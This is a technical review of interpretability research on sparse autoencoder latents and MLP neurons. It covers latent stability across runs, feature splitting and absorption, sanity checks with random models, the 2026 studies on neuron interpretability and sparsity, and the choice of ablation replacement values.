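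*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each latent reappeared across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted a latent as present in another run if that run had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. In the main setup, 52.2% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 9.8% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

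A similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so a "stable" latent can differ noticeably from run to run. But 0.7 is far above chance, since the best match among 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions would be around 0.15.

The unstable latents were also active less than half as often as stable ones, and their explanations more often mentioned fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions. The instability is therefore less worrying for someone who studies a prominent latent, but it is still a good reason not to base an argument on one latent from one run.

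The SAE's design makes a big difference:

| SAE design | Latents active per token | Share of variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| Top-k | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction reproduces. At about 60 active latents per token, the most stable design gave the worst reconstruction. More training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

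Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. They tested this on artificial data built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many sets of directions describe such a plane about equally well, and each run learns a different set.

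In GPT-2, too, the unstable latents span nearly the same subspace from one run to another. But this subspace is much bigger than a plane, with an effective size of 59% to 65% of the stream's 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500. Two dictionaries could agree on a subspace that large and still disagree about nearly everything a researcher wants to know. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

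Stability also doesn't show that the model uses a latent. In the two-neuron example, an SAE could learn latent s because X and Y often occurred together. That pattern would be in the data for every run, so every run could learn s even if no later layer read it.

The latents an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction and several benchmark scores were close to those of the full version. But under strict one-to-one matching, only 2% of the latents in one Gemma-2-2B dictionary matched latents in the full version at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. Two dictionaries can therefore score almost equally well on a benchmark but share few latents.

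### Splitting, absorption and combination

When researchers train a larger dictionary, one broad latent often becomes several narrow ones, which is called splitting. For Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary with 1 million latents had one for San Francisco, a dictionary with 4 million had two, and a dictionary with 34 million had eleven. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts.

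A model may well distinguish several aspects of San Francisco, so splitting the concept into several latents isn't necessarily a mistake. But what counts as "the San Francisco latent" then depends on how many latents the researcher chose for the dictionary, and ablating one of eleven may leave most of the concept in place.

Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" along perpendicular directions, each at strength 1. A dictionary could describe the token "short" with one latent for each direction, for a total activation of 2. It could also use a single "short" latent that points halfway between the two directions, with an activation of 1.41. The second option is sparser and loses nothing, since "short" always starts with S. The "starts with S" latent then activates on other S words but not on "short", even though the model still represents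 that word's first letter.

Lamsiyah and colleagues cite Chanin and colleagues (2025) on absorption and conclude that information can be present even when its latent is inactive. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic latent had similar gaps. It didn't fire on the Arabic prefix for "the", where another Arabic latent fired instead, so someone who used only the first latent to detect Arabic would miss that prefix. Training on more data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than the full version.

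A large dictionary can also combine independent concepts into single latents. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so that a blue square activates two. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The larger dictionary is sparser but reveals less about how the representation is built. With ten colours and ten shapes, separate latents would take 20 entries and combined ones 100, so only a large enough dictionary can use the combined ones. Making a dictionary bigger can therefore make its latents less basic.

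To find such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of the first. The meta-SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts tended to resemble latents from smaller dictionaries.

The meta-SAE result weakens the claim that latents are atomic, but it doesn't show that the parts are the model's real units. The meta-SAE is also trained to produce sparse descriptions, and its output depends on its size. In Bushnaq's hypothetical model, one circuit could use "elephant" and another could use "large", even though the "elephant" vector is a mixture of "large" and other vectors. The same could be true of "Einstein" and "scientist". To find out, researchers would have to look at which vectors later layers use.

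### Curved representations

Some models represent the days of the week roughly as a circle, and no single latent can describe a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how SAEs represent such shapes. They use "manifold" to mean a curved, low-dimensional structure on which a model's representations of a concept seem to lie.

An SAE could describe the whole shape with a small, fixed group of latents whose decoder vectors span the space around it, or it could use one latent for each part of the shape, such as one for each day. In Llama-3.1-8B, five SAE designs fell between these two approaches. They needed far more latents to reconstruct a curve than the curve had dimensions, and many of those latents overlapped. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that followed the last digit, and so became active every ten years,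 and others that carried information about the decade.

These curves affect the model's behaviour. When the researchers moved activations smoothly from the average for one value of a concept to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's answers changed smoothly too. So the SAEs kept the information but split it up in a way that made the curves hard to see.

Bhalla and colleagues think this explains several of the disappointing results about SAEs. SAEs trained with different seeds may divide the same curve at different points. Steering with one latent may also push activations off the curve. In the earlier example, the days lie on a circle of radius one, with Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). If a latent points at Friday, adding its vector at full strength to Tuesday gives (−0.28, 0.35), which is well inside the circle, in the direction halfway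 between Wednesday and Thursday. A researcher who expected "Friday" might conclude that the latent has the wrong label, when the problem is using vector addition to move around a circle.

Their explanation is plausible for days, years and colours, but they don't show how much of the instability across seeds comes from curves. A crowded flat region, like the plane in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data, would also produce this instability.

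### A coffee latent that fires on coffins

Ronge and colleagues repeated the basic demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 latents per layer. Many worked. A latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. When they turned the latent up, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Latents for regret, for lists and for hypothetical statements also behaved as their labels suggested.

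Another latent, labelled "references to coffee", turned out to respond to the token "coff". It was active on both "coffee shop" and "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. Normally the model wrote about a coffin. When they suppressed the latent, the model used alternatives such as "casket" instead.

The latent is fairly coherent, since its activity and its effect on the output both fit "coff". The model could still talk about burial, so the experiment had removed a piece of spelling and left the concept intact. The label was wrong, but anyone who tested it only on text about coffee would have found that the latent fired when expected and that suppressing it reduced mentions of coffee.

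Labels also didn't distinguish related latents. Layer 18 had five coffee latents, with descriptions such as "references to cafés and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to match each description, but the latents did not respond most strongly to the terms written for them. Another latent, labelled as being about climate change, was active on more than 96% of tokens. Even good labels didn't guarantee precise control. Turning a tennis latent up slightly changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a stronger setting produced tennis.

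These examples were chosen by hand, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They show that the basic demonstrations can be replicated in a second model, and that an automatic label can still be wrong in ways those demonstrations wouldn't reveal.

### Random models and random dictionaries

A high score for an explanation might reflect something the model learned or patterns already in the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on language models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the explanations scored about as well as those for trained models. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

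A random transformer still turns each word into a fairly consistent pattern of activity. An SAE can find that pattern and produce a latent that "the word *span*" accurately explains. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens. In trained models, but not in random ones, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens than those in earlier layers.

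Bricken and colleagues had run a similar control by shuffling their model's weights. They also got many single-word latents but couldn't make much sense of the others. This is consistent with the results of Heap and colleagues, who also found a clearer gap in explanation scores for their smallest models.

A high explanation score doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random GPT-2, explanation scores could still be high, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. Other measures do distinguish trained models from random ones, so the latents of a trained model aren't just artefacts of the text.

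Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed the decoder vectors at random values and trained only the encoder. In another, they fixed the encoder vectors. In a third, which they call soft-frozen, the decoder vectors could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

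In the main comparison, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on explanations, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on finding a concept with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing one fact about a subject without changing others.

The soft-frozen version did best, but its directions are not purely random, because training can still change them substantially. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can be 0.8 times the old direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction that training selects. With a completely fixed decoder, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58, compared with 0.79 for the soft-frozen version and 0.85 for a fully trained SAE. The editing score was also lower, at 0.57 to 0.62 compared with 0.72 to 0.74.

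The concept-finding test is harder to defend. In at least one setting, an SAE with a completely fixed decoder matched the trained SAE, and both scored 0.70. The dictionary had 73,728 latents, so many that some will correlate with almost any concept. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

They also tested SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time. A dictionary could reconstruct these activations fairly well without finding most of the directions that produced them. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the top-k design recovered 43%. When all directions were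 equally common, top-k recovered 99.9%, while one of the others found only 3 of the 3,200.

Top-k did best on the artificial activations but gave the least stable dictionaries for GPT-2, possibly because the artificial activations were sums of independent directions and GPT-2's may not be.

### Are latents useful?

A latent might be useful even if it is neither unique nor atomic. The fairest test is to compare it with simpler methods on the same task. Latents have often performed worse in these comparisons when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

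In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering and concept detection, simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute some of the early positive results for SAE classifiers to weak baselines, namely probes that used only the last token's activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues added probes in 2025 that could combine ordinary activations from many tokens, the apparent advantage of SAEs shrank.

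In CLaS-Bench, the language-steering benchmark mentioned earlier, a plain difference of averages scored twice as high as the SAE version. But the plain method used layer 20 and the SAE version layer 25, and researchers also selected their settings differently, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from using a dictionary. The result is still good evidence that the plain method was the better choice for this task in practice.

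Such comparisons may use the wrong SAE latents. Researchers usually pick a latent by when it is active, but steering depends on what its decoder vector does to the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish descriptions of what activates a latent from descriptions of what it contributes to the text, and a latent can do well on one and badly on the other. Choosing latents by their effect on the output should therefore improve steering. It would also make the comparison fairer, since the difference-of-averages method already uses examples of the desired behaviour.

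Anyone with enough examples to find the best latent could use them to construct a direction instead, so an SAE has a clearer advantage when nobody has examples yet. Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones, and failures on known concepts don't count against that use. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, grouped latents by which ones tended to be active together or to exclude each other, and found a curved representation of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text that they hadn't been looking for. No single latent in the group would have revealed it, though.

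Marks and colleagues (2025) use latents as parts of a larger explanation, called a sparse feature circuit, which shows how latents affect one another and the model's performance on a task. These circuits keep the SAE's reconstruction error as a separate component, so whatever the dictionary misses still reaches the later layers, and researchers can see how much of the behaviour depends on it. This approach doesn't require a canonical dictionary, because the claim is only that these particular latents affect this task. A dictionary trained with a different seed might give a different circuit for the same behaviour, and comparing the two would show which parts of the explanation depend on the dictionary.

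## Did the 2026 work on neurons settle which unit is right?

Researchers trained dictionaries because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the median neuron. During 2026, three teams returned to neurons in much larger models and found them easier to understand and use than most researchers had assumed. These results make neurons a serious option again, but they don't settle which unit is right, partly because the teams measured different things and called them all "neurons".

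### Circuits built from neurons

A circuit is a small set of a model's components that accounts for some behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared circuits made of MLP neurons with circuits made of SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was grammatical agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". For each of four sentence patterns, they chose a circuit using 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 other pairs.

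In the test, they kept the circuit's members at their actual values, set all other units of the same kind to their averages, and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb form. If m is that preference,

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_full is the preference of the unmodified model and m_none is the preference when every unit is at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone restores the full preference. They also did the reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping everything else, which should bring the same fraction down to 0.

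Ablating every neuron separately to find the important ones would take too long. Researchers instead estimate a neuron's effect by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by the slope of the preference with respect to that activation. This estimate can be wrong when the functions between the activation and the preference are curved. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the slope over several steps. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP, which treats each curved function as multiplication by a fixed number.

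SiLU(2), for instance, is 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. RelP holds the 0.88 fixed, so slope times input gives exactly 1.76, whereas using the true slope at 2, which is 1.09, would give 2.18. When two values are multiplied, as the gate and up values are, RelP halves the credit each receives. With an up value of 3, the activation is 5.28, and each factor is credited with 2.64 instead of the full 5.28. RelP is used only to select the neurons, and the ablations that test them use the original model.

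About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to get nearly perfect scores in both tests. A neuron that matters at two token positions counts twice. The neuron circuits were therefore about as small as circuits of SAE latents.

Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they treated the entries of the MLP's output vector, which is added to the residual stream, as neurons. Unlike actual neurons, these entries don't each pass through a nonlinearity. Circuits made of them were about 100 times larger than circuits made of actual neurons.

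Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large estimated effect and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched the groups other researchers had found in a different model using a type of transcoder. Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

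The grammar result is stronger than the Dallas one, where the researchers chose the 23 neurons based on their descriptions and picked a separate steering strength for each group. Some labels in the Dallas example are also imprecise, since one of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. But even the grammar result shows only that a few neurons are enough for one simple choice, and those neurons could also belong to many unrelated circuits.

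### The old evidence reread

That leaves open whether single neurons have single meanings, as Cammarata argued in October 2026. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped write the 2020 essay in which a car signal seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. The essay described the circuit as an example of superposition, in which the network stored the car in a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron reads that combination. To Cammarata's knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit that could be an example of this kind of superposition.

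The new reading has better evidence than the old one because it is based on what later neurons use instead of what the dog neurons seem to represent. It removes the best-known example of superposition in a real image model, but it can't show that superposition is absent everywhere else.

Researchers originally found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata also retrained this network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts together, the smaller networks should have had more mixed neurons.

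This is good evidence that the task doesn't require mixed neurons, and that lack of space wasn't why the last layer was so confusing. It doesn't show whether the original network's neurons were mixed. To answer that, Cammarata retrained the original architecture and followed its least legible neurons as they developed. They had spread into neighbouring concepts, a pattern Cammarata calls recursive generalization. In a language model, for example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

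The history explains why such different inputs share a neuron. But the finished neuron still responds to all of them, and ablating it will affect all of them. Cammarata considers why they share it more important than how many do, because an orderly history gives researchers something to study, while arbitrary packing would not.

Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have a single main job, sometimes along with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and his team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

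The news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) includes reactions from three other researchers who were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's objection is compatible with Cammarata's estimate, since someone could label every neuron in a model and still not know how they work together.

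### Strong activations and their descriptions

A month later, Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, published measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In each layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, for example, it would rise to about 2.06, and the probability of a typical correct token would fall by about 6%.

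The model couldn't do without the same 92.2% of neurons on every token, because the set of zeroed neurons changes and a neuron that is weak on one token may be among the strongest on the next. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that most of what these neurons contribute to the model's predictions comes when they are strongly active. A description of a neuron's strong activations therefore covers much of its contribution.

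Next, the researchers asked how many different things a neuron does. For each context, they traced which earlier neurons drove the neuron's activation and which later ones used its output. They then grouped contexts with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for the overwhelming share of the neuron's effect. One neuron was mainly about Colorado, with a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

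Modes improve on lists of top examples because they include what later neurons do with a neuron's output. Texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the model processes them the same way, and similar-looking texts can belong to different modes.

Language-model agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Tigges and colleagues checked these in several ways:

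- Given a description, another language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- Given a description, a language model could write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.
- Values simulated from the description recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.

Telling a neuron's examples apart from random text is an easy test for a description to pass. If a neuron responded to all the western states, the description "Colorado" might still separate its examples from random passages about cooking or software. If text written from the description strongly activates the neuron, then the description captures something the neuron responds to, but the neuron might respond to other inputs as well.

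In the third and most demanding test, the researchers ablate the neuron, replace its missing activations with the simulated ones, and measure how much of the damage this undoes. They report the result as a share of a ceiling, the most damage that could be undone. Suppose ablation raises the loss by 0.10 and the ceiling is 0.08. Recovering 73% of the ceiling then means recovering about 0.058, or 58% of the total damage. The figure applies to the neuron's high activations, so it doesn't measure how well a description covers the weak ones. Within that range, it tests a description by its effect on the model, and researchers seldom tested earlier automatic labels this way.

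### What a neuron writes

All the work above starts from when a neuron is active. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, started instead from what a neuron adds to the residual stream. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, with models including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

They read the neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens measures how a small change at one layer affects the final layer, averaged over many positions in many texts. Passing that average effect through the model's output matrix gives a list of the tokens that a vector makes more or less likely.

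One neuron in layer 28 adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Someone who looked only at the inputs would see hacking tools and the Bible, and would probably call the neuron polysemantic. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it writes the reverse of its output vector, as the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B does.

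Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Whether a neuron responds to unrelated inputs is a separate question, because the architecture fixes the vector a neuron writes, apart from its strength and sign. A neuron that fires in fifty unrelated contexts still adds only one concept if its vector represents one concept. The neuron that Bricken and colleagues found for citations, dialogue, web requests and Korean text might also add only one, if all four contexts called for similar output.

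The two contexts in the "John" example, the password-cracking program and the apostle, also have a word in common and little else. The neuron resembles the dictionary latent that responded to both "coffee" and "coffin". It has a clear function, but ablating it would do little to remove the model's knowledge of password cracking.

The J-lens describes a vector by the tokens it promotes, so it may reveal little about a neuron with a different function, such as directing a later attention head. Anthropic also reported in October 2026 that some text positions contribute so much noise that they corrupt the lens's average. An improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor results.

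Besides using readouts, Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. They found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. The need to change many neurons fits the earlier experiments on knowledge neurons, in which zeroing about four neurons left most of an answer's probability in place.

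In a companion piece, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). They selected neurons using each neuron's strongest examples, automatic description and J-lens readout, without training anything on labelled data. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they did about as well as trained methods.

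Those are good results for units that need no training beyond the model's own. Dictionaries have had their clearest advantage when researchers have no labelled examples, and neurons are now competitive in that setting. Neurons also keep their positions when someone trains a model further, so a researcher can compare each neuron before and after the training. Shone and Dunlap used this to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that other training had altered. With a dictionary, the researcher would first have to check that it still fits the new model.

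### Poles, modes and output vectors

These studies are often cited together as showing that "neurons are interpretable". They support somewhat different claims:

| Study | What it counts | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | A neuron at one token position | About 200 are enough for a choice between two verb forms |
| Cammarata | A pole, or one sign of a neuron's activation | About 90% have one main job |
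| Tigges and colleagues | Modes, the groups of contexts in which a neuron plays the same part | Most neurons have one mode or one dominant mode |
| Shone and Dunlap | What a neuron adds to the stream | It is rarely two unrelated concepts at once |

Older claims about polysemantic neurons covered everything that makes a neuron respond. Showing that one pole (a neuron's positive or negative side) has a single function is a weaker result. If 90% of poles have one function and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one function at each pole. Even those neurons can have two functions in total. For example, if a neuron is positive on legal text and negative on baseball, each pole has one function, but ablating the neuron affects both subjects.

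A ReLU neuron's activation is never negative, so the neuron has only one pole. Comparing it with one pole of a SwiGLU neuron is reasonable for studying what activates a neuron, but not for studying the effect of removing one. One pole can also combine two situations, since a SwiGLU neuron can reach a positive activation in two ways.

Modes raise a more difficult problem. If the Colorado neuron has the same activation on a sentence about Denver and on one about a tornado, later layers can't distinguish the two using this neuron alone. They need other information, often from other neurons. In that case, the distinction depends on a combination of neurons, which is a direction. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations matter is still an open question.

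The steering result mixes units in another way. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", but the experiment adds the vector without the gate. The result is therefore evidence about a direction taken from a neuron, as it would be about a direction taken from a latent if the experiment had used a decoder vector. The detection test uses the neuron's own activation, although the researchers chose the neurons partly by what their output vectors contribute.

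### How many neurons does a prediction need?

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tried a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They measured how many neurons in each model had to stay on per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

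| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

This counts against neurons if the goal is an explanation that a person can read. Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had a perfectly clear meaning, a complete account of one token would be far too long. The claim that neurons are sparse depends on the share of neurons involved rather than the number.

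This result is consistent with the 200 neurons in the grammar circuit. That circuit had to reproduce only the difference between two verb forms, with the other neurons kept at their averages, whereas here the model had to predict every token of ordinary text with the other neurons set to zero. Even in the simpler setting, Arora and colleagues thought a reasonably complete circuit had too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they called for better ways to group them.

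inneratom-ai also questioned the 92.2% figure itself. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. Counting its 512 neurons, the model kept 832 of 4,608 active neurons, or about 18% instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss. That is still sparse, and sparser than any of the Gemma models, but less so than the headline number.

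Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If the router sends mostly legal text to one expert, a neuron there will respond mostly to legal text even if it isn't selective itself. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. They haven't yet checked this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being routed.

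*The Expert Strikes Back* reports a related pattern across twelve models. Units in mixture-of-experts designs were more likely to respond to a single concept, and the effect was stronger when fewer experts were active at once. In Cammarata's audits, however, dense and mixture-of-experts models were roughly similar. The simplest way to resolve this disagreement would be to repeat the mode and description tests on a dense model.

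### Thresholds and text

As Cammarata says, the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Looking only at strong activations in smaller samples, Cammarata estimated that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures, but that is a looser standard than having one main function.

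The choice of threshold can change how we describe a neuron. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on each of 100 tokens about the Titanic and 2 on each of 900 tokens about other ships. If we count only activations above half the maximum, every example is about the Titanic. If we count all activations equally, 90% of the examples are about other ships. If we weight tokens by activation, the Titanic totals 1,000 and other ships total 1,800, so the smaller activations still dominate. "Titanic", "ships, especially the Titanic" and "two related jobs" are all fair descriptions of this neuron.

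The ablation by Tigges and colleagues gives some support for concentrating on strong activations, since removing the weak ones did modest damage. But it ranked activations within each layer, not within each neuron's own range, so it doesn't provide a threshold for individual neurons. Cammarata is sceptical of using one threshold for all neurons, and included an overall score mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one. The score is best read as a rough indication that most neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test it.

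The choice of text matters as well as the threshold. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that explanations have to work on unusual text, because interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate unexpected behaviour. The post proposes tests on gibberish, rare tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and new patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. A minimum standard would be that the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

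These are proposals for experiments, so they aren't evidence that the descriptions fail, but researchers have good reason to run them. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the apparent meaning of a coordinate in BERT changed from one dataset to another. A description that works on 10 billion tokens of ordinary text could also omit the rare case that a safety researcher cares about.

### Superposition in one place but not another

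The two sides may disagree less than it seems, because they often study different parts of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that a well-trained model working near its capacity uses something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons.

Linsefors's first reason is noise. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, all of which write to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap. Two random directions in a space that size typically overlap by only 1/64, or about 0.016. But if 1,000 neurons each write a vector of length one in a random direction, their combined projection onto any other direction is typically about 0.5. Linsefors thinks that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference. Her second reason is that the stream needs compression much more than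 the neurons do.

She adds that the network would probably lose more by correcting the resulting errors than it gained. Her last reason is empirical. A Goodfire method called VPD, which splits a model's weights into components, found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. If MLPs packed in more mechanisms than they have neurons, one would expect more components than neurons. The count could be too low, though, because VPD could merge several mechanisms into one component or miss some.

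If Linsefors is right, the 2026 results weaken the case for training SAEs on MLP neurons, as Bricken and colleagues did, but leave the case for training them on the residual stream mostly intact. Directions and dictionary latents could be useful for describing what the stream contains, and neurons for describing how MLPs change it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity and superposition are different things, so we can't infer from a readable neuron whether the stream it writes to is in superposition.

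Not everyone accepts the claim about neurons. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* still describes MLP neurons as polysemantic. It replaces them with transcoder latents and reports that connections between latents are generally easier to interpret. Its model has one layer and only 2.9 million parameters, so its results may not apply to the neurons of a model ten thousand times larger.

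Its main finding would be a problem for either unit. Even perfectly clear units have to pass signals through a crowded stream, and the overlap between their vectors creates connections that serve no purpose. In this model, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other signals normally outweigh it. Removing the least effective 70% of such connections raised the loss by only 0.01, but the size of a connection did not reliably show whether it helped. Someone who labelled every neuron correctly and then read the circuit from the weights alone could still describe connections that the model never uses.

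## What do ablation and steering show about each unit?

Many of the claims so far rest on experiments in which researchers removed a unit or added one to the activations. Removing a unit means replacing its value with another number, since the later layers still need an input. The result can depend heavily on which number the researcher picks.

### What to put in the unit's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the usual replacements, which answer different questions:

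| Ablation | Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the unit contributes nothing? |
| Mean | The unit's average over a dataset | What happens if the unit has the same typical value on every input? |
| Resample | Its value on another input, chosen at random | What happens if the unit responds to the wrong input? |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched input that differs in one respect | What happens if the unit misses that one difference? |
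| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | How well can the model do without the unit's information about the input? |

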